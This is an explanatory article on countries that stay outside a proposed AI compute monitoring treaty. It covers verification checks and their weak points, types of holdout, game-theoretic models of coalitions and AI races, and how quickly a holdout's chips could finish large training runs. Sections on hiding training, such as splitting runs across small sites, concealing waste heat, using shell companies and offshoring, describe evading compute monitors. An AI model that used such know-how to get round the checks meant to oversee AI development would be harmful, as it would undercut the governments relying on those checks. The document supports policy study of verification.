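# Countries outside an AI compute monitoring agreement: the holdout problem

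## What would a compute monitoring coalition check, and who counts as a holdout?

A compute monitoring agreement is a proposed kind of treaty under which countries would monitor, and in most versions limit, the largest artificial intelligence (AI) training runs by tracking the computing power, or "compute", they use. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and an agreement would set a FLOP threshold above which a run needs monitoring or becomes illegal. The target is frontier training, meaning runs large enough to produce models at or beyond the level of the best existing ones. The countries that accept the monitoring form the coalition. Some countries would probably stay outside it, and developers could then move their training to those countries, which is called leakage.

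No agreement of this kind was in force in December 2026. Only drafts exist, and three of them differ mainly in who acts first.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks), published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would ban training above a set size, put their AI chips under joint monitoring and bring in other countries later. The paper describes the treaty as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political will is missing.

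*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (December 2025) proposes that countries other than the superpowers start the coalition and use export controls and escalating sanctions to bring in the rest. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The paper leaves the checking to a system like MIRI's.

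*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet an international agency's safety and security rules. Belfield expects the agreement to grow out of existing export controls among the United States and its allies, which together control the supply of these chips.

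### Why large training runs are hard to hide

All three drafts focus mainly on hardware, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI model, are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons to monitor chips. The compute needed for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, developers have to house it in large clusters, an inspector can count it, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield, drawing on earlier joint work, estimates that the most advanced AI chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so an agreement could exempt phones and laptops.

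A frontier training run keeps thousands of AI chips busy for months. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so developers pack them into a few very large buildings that need industrial-scale power and cooling. Belfield gives the example of a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus next to the nuclear plant that feeds it. That much power is about the output of one large reactor, and its use is difficult to disguise.

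But frontier training is visible partly because developers currently have no reason to hide it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a ban would change this. A government set on cheating could spread one run over many sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, none of which would stand out the way a giant campus does. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for the worst case by assuming that training spread across sites will lose almost no efficiency, in which case monitors would have to cover small data centres as well as big ones.

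### Which checks need the host country's consent

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect forbidden training or undeclared data centres and sort them by the cooperation they require. A country can carry out some of them alone, from outside; arms controllers call these national technical means. For others the suspected country has to let inspectors in. A few depend on rules about the chips themselves, for example chips that transmit their own location. With a few more checks from the other proposals added, the picture looks like this:

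| Check | What it can show | Host country's consent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat | Not needed | Underground sites; heat pumped into a large body of water |
| Customs, sales and payment records | Chips and machinery on the move | Not needed if the seller's country is a member | Shell companies; home-made or older chips |
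| Informants and espionage | Whatever insiders know | Not needed | Small teams and tight secrecy |
| Grid and power records | The rough size of a site | Needed, unless spies obtain the data | A data centre inside a power station |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Needed once the chip has arrived | Smuggling and unreported resale |
| Declarations of data centres | Where the large clusters are | Needed | Sites left off the list |
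| On-site inspections | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | Needed | Sites the inspectors do not know about |
| Workload checks | Whether the chips are training a large model | Needed | Deceptive operators; chips outside the count |

Power data is harder to collect from holdouts than from members. A member's regulator can order a domestic utility to hand over its meter readings, but it has no such authority over a foreign one. Wasil and colleagues classify energy monitoring as a method that needs no consent, and they describe doing it through espionage and devices that measure activity on the grid.

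The coalition would then have to convert the power readings into an estimate of computation. Suppose a site draws 150 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses 1.5 kilowatts (illustrative round figures). The site could be running about 100,000 chips, and multiplying that number by the speed of each chip and the length of the run gives an upper limit on the FLOP. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates are coarse and may catch only large violations. The estimates also provide little information about what the chips were doing. Answering chatbot queries and training a new model both use a lot of electricity, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish them using power readings if the operator is a state that wants to deceive.

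Inspectors can find out more. Low-technology inspections are already possible, with people visiting the data centre, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave. Under the MIRI draft, which MIRI's *Summary* goes through article by article, members move all but their smallest clusters into monitored facilities, report large runs and can request inspections of one another's facilities at short notice. The factories that make AI chips are also monitored or shut down.

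Besides counting chips, a coalition would need to check how they are used. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, called compute accounting. The operator logs what the chips did, the verifier re-runs part of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. No such trusted data centre exists yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort, assuming the monitored country cooperates.

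Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, Belfield notes, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. These methods worked fairly well for missiles and test explosions, but they are poorly suited to monitoring computation because a satellite photo of a data center doesn't show what program is running inside.

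### What remains at a non-member's border

A country that never signed the agreement has not promised to declare its data centres, its utilities answer to its own government, and coalition inspectors have no right to enter its server halls. The coalition therefore cannot count on grid records or inspections there. A chip registry also loses much of its value, because members can record what they sold and to whom, but only the buyer's side can confirm where the chips are a year later.

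The coalition would still have satellite pictures, trade records and spies. According to Harack and colleagues, such unilateral methods can show broadly what another state is building, such as its investment in compute and power, but can't reliably reveal the details of its computations. The coalition would therefore have a fair idea of how much a non-member could train, but would have to guess what it was training. Members would then tend to judge outsiders by capacity, so an honest non-member with a big cloud industry would look much the same as a dishonest one.

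Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. If the countries that make AI chips are members, they know how many chips their factories have shipped. Subtracting the chips that members have declared gives an upper limit on how many everyone else holds. This limit doesn't count chips that non-members make themselves, and smuggling makes it harder to tell which non-members hold the rest. Scher and Thiergart conclude that even with the best tools they can identify, verification needs some participation from the countries being monitored.

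The coalition's rules can have territorial or origin-based coverage. Territorial rules apply to a data centre because it is in a member country. Origin-based rules apply to chips, wherever they are now, because members designed them, made them or made the equipment used to make them. Inspections and grid records are territorial, while sales records are a limited form of origin-based coverage.

### Four kinds of holdout

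A holdout is a country outside the coalition that has, hosts or could obtain enough AI chips to matter. A non-member with no chips and no prospect of getting any is not a holdout in this sense, even if it strongly objects to the treaty. Holdouts vary a lot in their motives and in which checks might work on them.

The mildest kind of holdout is an indifferent state, with few chips, no plans for frontier training and no strong opinion about the agreement. In a post on countries outside its proposed treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that even harmless outsiders are a burden because someone has to pay to monitor them. The cost is highest early on, when many countries are outside and few members share the work. It may especially deter small countries, which have less intelligence capacity. For a country whose chip imports stay low, trade records and an occasional satellite pass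 would probably be enough.

A host sells space and power to foreign developers, and may have hardly any AI researchers itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on tracing hardware shipments or location. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why the chip-making countries would keep supplying it. The host's chips and customers both come from abroad, so members may hold records on both even though they cannot enter the data centre. MIRI's draft would also forbid members' own citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, a rule aimed at the developers renting capacity rather than the host.

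Rivals are harder to deal with. A rival has its own AI programme, with researchers, data centres and perhaps a chip industry, and it stays out because it wants to continue that programme. If it makes its own chips, they never pass through a member's customs. The MIRI team also expects a rival to keep improving its algorithms and hardware, which would reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous run. The team describes a scenario in which a government rushes to build superintelligence because it thinks it can succeed before anyone stops it. Other countries, unsure whether they can prevent this, then drop the agreement and race as well. The rivals differ by proposal. If US allies set up Belfield's scheme without China, China is the obvious rival. Under the middle-power agreement, both the United States and China could start outside.

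The remaining case is a member that opens its own data centres to inspectors, passes every inspection, and does the forbidden work on a non-member's territory. The MIRI team worries about this offshoring mainly because it damages trust, since members that suspect each other of it have less reason to keep to the limits themselves. Inspections at home will not find the work. Payments to shell companies, researchers who move abroad and whistleblowers are better leads, though each depends on some luck.

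Countries can move gradually from one category to another, possibly without any change visible in satellite images. An indifferent state that leases land for a very large data centre has become a host, and a host whose government starts training its own frontier models on the machines is becoming a rival.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments had begun to discuss controlling frontier AI, but they were still some way from a compute monitoring system. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated September 21, warned that rapid development poses serious risks to safety and security. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

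The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

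The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and the developers among them promise ways to shut their models down. The declaration contains nothing about counting chips, declaring data centres or admitting inspectors to them. The Dutch text lists "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text omits it from the same sentence. Neither of the two countries that MIRI's draft requires at the start has signed. Of the five places that Belfield names as home to the key chip companies, Japan and the Netherlands have signed, but the United States, Taiwan and South Korea have not.

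On November 23, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His appeal did not include treaty text. At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants asked for more chips, proposing regional pools of processors to give countries a basic level of computing power, while the draft treaties proposed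 to count and restrict chips.

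## Why do countries stay outside, and when does one outsider matter?

Wanting to win an AI race is only one reason a country might refuse to join a compute monitoring agreement. The delegates in Barbados who asked for more chips, for example, might see an agreement that counts and restricts chips as an obstacle to their countries' development.

### Motives for staying out

The most general motive is free-riding. If other countries' restraint makes the world safer, a country outside the agreement is safer too, without having given anything up. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review of AI dangers, describes how countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would like to keep their own development advantages. Even close allies of the coalition may be tempted, because a country can free-ride without being hostile or disputing the facts.

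Hosting data centres also earns a country rent, taxes and payments for electricity. If an agreement pushed training out of member countries, developers would be willing to pay more for sites elsewhere, so this motive for staying outside would grow stronger as more countries joined. This is an inference, since no such agreement exists yet.

Some governments may stay outside because they hope to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a belief that the first country to do so could dominate the world, and quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they doubt that the United States and China are racing yet. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach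 superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. They worry that talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

A government could also object on grounds of sovereignty, even if it never planned a large training run, because inspectors who check workloads would enter buildings that may also hold trade secrets or military work. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether states would accept the monitoring that a limit on superintelligence needs. Small countries also face the problem of paying for their share of the monitoring.

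A country may also stay outside because its government doesn't believe in the risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. The rest put the chance lower, and a government that listens to them can refuse to join in good faith.

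Disbelief is a bigger problem when many countries can go ahead. If each government makes its own estimate of the danger, the one with the lowest estimate acts first, even if nearly all the others think it reckless. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes presumably had nowhere near enough chips for frontier training, so far fewer governments could act on a low estimate.

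### What outsiders cost the members

Outsiders can weaken a coalition without training anything dangerous. MIRI's post on non-parties describes both the cost of monitoring them and a commercial problem. Companies in member countries have to pay for compliance, while less careful companies elsewhere can sell similar services for less. The companies that lose business then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining.

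Companies in non-member countries would lobby too. They could make huge profits by developing AI close to superintelligence, without having to pay for the damage if it went wrong. MIRI expects the reluctance to spread, since even responsible companies would be wary of competing with these firms.

Researchers can also move. Fairly few people know how to advance frontier AI, so a handful of departures could help an outside programme a great deal. If an outsider gets a more capable model than members allow themselves, simply running that model becomes more dangerous.

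These arguments have no measurements behind them. The commercial one probably depends on where the agreement sets its threshold. A ban on only the largest runs would cost most companies little, while rules that cover everyday products would give many of them a reason to lobby. Either way, the competition is worst while the coalition is small and most rival companies are outside it.

### Why voluntary coalitions tend to stay small

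Economists found the same difficulty in environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member stays because it is in its own interest.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed and states the two standard stability conditions. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Members choose their policy together, as if they were one country, while each outsider acts in its own interest.

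A small game with invented numbers illustrates these conditions. It has ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, so a state that does this alone ends up 2.5 worse off. If a coalition restrains itself together, each member loses 3.5 and gains 1 for every member, so the members are better off only if there are at least four of them, and smaller coalitions don't restrain themselves.

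| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody restrains) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 9 |

In a coalition of four, a state that leaves gets 0, because the other three then abandon restraint too, so it stays and gets 0.5. In a coalition of five, a state gets 1.5 if it stays but 4 if it leaves, because the other four continue without it. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fifth member. The stable coalition therefore has four members, and the ten states together get 26, compared with 65 if all of them showed restraint.

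Each of the four members stays because it knows the agreement would collapse without it. A fifth member would not have that reason to stay. The six outsiders also do eight times as well as the members, so every state would rather be outside.

The published models are similarly discouraging. Grabisch and colleagues report that Barrett's 1994 paper and another from the same period found that typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. A later paper with the usual cost and benefit curves found that at most four join, however many countries there are. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, an agreement can achieve little more than no agreement would.

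These results depend on strong assumptions. In the ten-state game, a state that leaves a five-member coalition assumes the other four will stay. If it expected the whole agreement to collapse, even a coalition of all ten could hold together. Models with farsighted countries, which consider who else would leave or join, fall between these two cases. Grabisch and colleagues also find that a penalty for leaving can make the stable coalition larger. In the ten-state game, any penalty above 2.5 for being outside would be enough, though Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that threats of strong trade restrictions are credible.

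The assumption of identical states fits AI least well. AI chips and the factories that make them are concentrated in a few countries, so a coalition of four could cover most frontier training or almost none of it, depending on which four joined. But differences between countries do not automatically solve the problem. One model of climate agreements in the same review produced large coalitions of unequal countries, but only by including countries that contributed little to the common good.

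### When a single outsider can spoil everything

In a weakest-link game, restraint works only if every state restrains. Suppose each state still loses 3.5 by restraining, but every state gets 10 if all ten restrain and 0 if even one does not.

When all ten states are inside, a state that stays gets 10 minus 3.5, or 6.5, and a state that leaves gets 0. No state wants to leave and free-ride, because leaving would destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy. But if no other state restrains itself, a state that does loses 3.5 and gains nothing. Universal restraint and no restraint are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect of one another.

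The ten states need to trust each other a lot, because each gains from restraint only if the chance that all nine others restrain is above 35%. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to restrain. With fifty states, that figure rises to about 98%. Inspections are valuable here because a state that can see the others restraining has no reason to stop restraining itself. In the earlier game, the coalition would stay at four states even with perfect information.

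Trust is no longer enough if a state expects to gain more than 6.5 by racing, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or the prize enormous. That state will leave even if it is certain that the others will restrain themselves. The nine remaining states then lose 3.5 each for as long as they keep restraining themselves. In the first game, one departure from a full coalition would only have lowered each remaining member's gain from 6.5 to 5.5.

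### Which game fits which harm

Ordinary accidents, such as a faulty system that damages a power grid, are closest to the first game. Each developer adds its own chance of an accident, so if nine out of ten states show restraint, most of the risk disappears.

Some misuse, such as scams and break-ins, probably grows with the number of capable models in circulation. But a single developer can also give everyone a dangerous capability by publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it, and the agreement's members cannot undo the release. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that open-weight models have already put significant potential for harm into circulation.

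How much one outsider matters for loss of control depends largely on how bad it would be. MIRI thinks that a single unaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, which makes this a weakest-link game where one reckless project outside the agreement would cancel the caution of all the members. Someone who expects serious but limited damage from each failure would treat loss of control like accidents, and would consider a coalition that is nine-tenths complete well worth having.

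Neither game describes competition for military advantage, because one state's gain is another's loss. A lead is easier to win when other states hold back, so a state that cares mainly about power gains most from racing when the coalition is working well. Its neighbours then have a reason to race even if they never worried about accidents.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyzes the difference for two players. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one, and so on. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 and exposes both players to an expected damage of *r*.

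In the first case, the risks add up, so two projects cause twice the damage of one. If *r* is 0.75, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both then end up with −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if neither started. If *r* is 1.5, starting hurts even the player who starts, so neither does.

If such projects are either all safe or all disastrous, the risks do not add up, and with *r* at 1.5 two outcomes are stable. In one, neither player starts a project and both get 0. In the other, both start and each gets −0.5. A player who backed out alone would then get −1.5, since the other's project does the damage anyway. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable, each of whom lights candles because the neighbour does. He thinks the truth probably lies between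 the two versions.

### What formal models of AI races assume

Much of the argument over whether an agreement can last depends on the payoffs that each modeller chooses. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models two equally strong players, where whoever builds superintelligence first determines the outcome for both. Mutual restraint is stable once the chance of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 10% is enough. The threshold does not depend on how much a player would hate to lose the race, because a player cannot lose while the other side pauses.

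*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) reaches a similar result for states that put their own survival first. It describes the race as a trust dilemma in which cooperation and racing are both stable outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns 5 points to each side if neither races and 3 to a side that races alone. With those numbers, a side that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But a leader who valued racing alone at 6 would race even with that trust, and the mathematics doesn't rule out that valuation.

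Roussel and colleagues let the payoffs vary. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The main variable is *C*, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges of *C*. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide the winner.

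Unequal states can behave differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 3. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". This is awkward for a coalition, because the leaders' restraint makes staying out attractive to a trailing rival.

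The model has only two countries, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) suggests the same for firms, which it models as dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed and the risk of doom rises. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If countries behave like these firms, another capable holdout would also make the existing racers less careful.

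A holdout that is far behind may add no danger yet. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they stop for good. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, so a trailing firm adds no risk until it passes the leader's level. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster.

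Better monitoring does not always help in this model, because each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. When trust is moderate, faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting, and can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop early. That outcome returns only when detection becomes faster still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to states. If so, a country might stay outside simply because it wants to see the others stop first.

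Members can also defect later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in limits, considers which agreement would least increase the first defector's chance of winning a race. An agreement that only verifies how members use their chips may do badly on this test, because a member could suddenly use those chips to race.

### What a delay is worth

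A limit on compute may only delay dangerous AI systems, although most of these models assume that restraint can last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls controls on inputs such as chips transient, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs. Rendall and colleagues also expect widely available hardware to be enough for superintelligence in the long run. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage, but also warns that an agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait to start one.

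People working on AI safety may still need time more than anything else. Before a US-China meeting planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued that efforts to control AI lacked time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could create more of it.

How useful the time is depends on what happens during it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed up to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below 1. The firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety knowledge advances.

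The following thresholds use profit figures from an example by Fudenberg and Koh and assume a constant rate of disaster once the leader is ahead. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, permanent pacing cannot last when the disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable, and above 1 an all-out race is no longer stable. If safety advances at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is then worthwhile even at fairly low risk, because firms give up little speed to stay safe. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can race unseen for a while builds up a lead before its rival responds.

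The invented numbers from the weakest-link game give a rough idea of how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. If each state loses 10 from a disaster and 3.5 from restraint, the extra years must lower the chance of disaster by at least 35 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if temporary restraint meant a smaller loss, or if people valued the extra years for their own sake. If safety research stalled during the delay, members would gain only the extra years.

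A halt by the leading country alone would probably not gain enough time. MIRI expects the country in second place to catch up and then continue as before. A coalition that includes both would gain more time, roughly as long as the strongest holdout needs to reach the level at which the members stopped. That depends mainly on how many chips the holdout has.

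## How much can a holdout do with the chips it has?

A large training run needs a certain number of operations, so a country with few chips can still complete it if it waits long enough. The time follows from a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used)

The share of capacity used is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) assumes a share of 40% for a developer that has worked hard on efficiency. Estimates usually use the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10^15 operations per second.

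Suppose a holdout owns 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, they perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about eight years. With 100,000 chips, the larger run also takes about 29 days.

Most governments could afford a thousand chips. MIRI's draft treaty puts the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million, excluding power and buildings. It also lists the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, as about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The 1,000 chips could perform that much computation in just under four months.

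These times are too short for a real project, though, because they assume one well-connected cluster used only for the training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy ideas from richer rivals, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If a holdout needed three quarters of its chip time for experiments, the 10^24 run would take four months instead of one.

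### MIRI's thresholds and the number of unmonitored chips

Under MIRI's draft, anyone may carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and the draft forbids larger ones. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Members must also keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility.

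The chip limit supports the FLOP limits. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so owners of so few chips could exceed the lower limit but would struggle to exceed the higher one. Under the assumptions used above, the times would be 18 days and about five years. MIRI's times are shorter because it assumes 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

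MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the thresholds are a gamble, since nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take. MIRI therefore set the ban below the compute used to train the best existing models. The lower threshold is harder to enforce because smaller runs are easier to hide, and MIRI concedes that the coalition probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. A reader of MIRI's post objected that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, in which case no threshold could be enforced and governments would need a different plan.

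A holdout has not accepted any of these limits, so the risk it poses depends on how many unmonitored chips it has. According to MIRI's draft, the coalition cannot ignore old chips even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. An agreement that covered 99% of that stock would leave 171,000 H100-equivalents outside. Those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 17 days if they were in a single cluster. After two more years of growth at the same rate, they would make up less than 0.1% of the world's stock but could still finish the run in 17 days.

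### Which countries have enough chips

Estimates of compute by country differ. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, gives the United States 75% of frontier AI compute, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and all other countries about 5%. It draws on the Federal Reserve and the research group Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, measured by electrical power. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of their chips are in other countries.

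Even a small share of the world's AI compute can amount to many chips. If the 5% share for other countries applies to Stanford HAI's total, those countries hold about 850,000 H100-equivalents. A country with a tenth of those could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 34 days.

France is one example outside the two superpowers. The French company Mistral's cluster of 13,800 chips went live in June 2026, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). The chips are newer and faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed they could do 10^24 FLOP in about two days and 10^26 in seven months.

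Other countries have announced much larger sites. HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia, plans to install up to about 600,000 chips, enough to finish a 10^26 run in five days. Europe 2031 counts announced projects of at least one gigawatt each, totalling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. For comparison, all the world's AI chips together needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

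Many of these chips may never arrive. In June 2026, companies had deployed just under 5% of the chips from Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell generation that Air Street Press was tracking, and about 80% had only been announced. A coalition that formed soon would therefore face much smaller stocks of chips outside the United States and China than one that formed after the planned sites opened.

### How fast the required compute falls

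A stock of chips that is too small today may be large enough later, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although better training data probably accounts for much of it. MIRI's draft uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four years. The holdout could then reach it with its 1,000 chips in 36 days instead of eight years.

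Without an agreement, this would not be enough to catch up. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and their developers benefit from better algorithms too. A holdout with 1,000 chips would therefore fall further behind every year. But if an agreement held its members at a fixed level, the holdout would slowly gain on them.

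How slowly a holdout catches up depends on how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, and estimates from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a rate of about threefold a year from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute and found a median of about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 400. The paper calls this method quite unreliable, and its main statistical method gives sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at capability levels that some model has already reached, the relevant case for a holdout trying to catch up. Despite the title, its overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

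*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments and finds a lower figure. Most of the gains it measured came from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) converts the paper's results to a 2.23-fold gain per year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. Ho's own best guess is tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

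The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Time on 1,000 H100s after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 19 months | 4 months |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 11 months | 36 days |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 80 days | 2 days |
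| 10-fold | Ho | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 7 days | 26 minutes |

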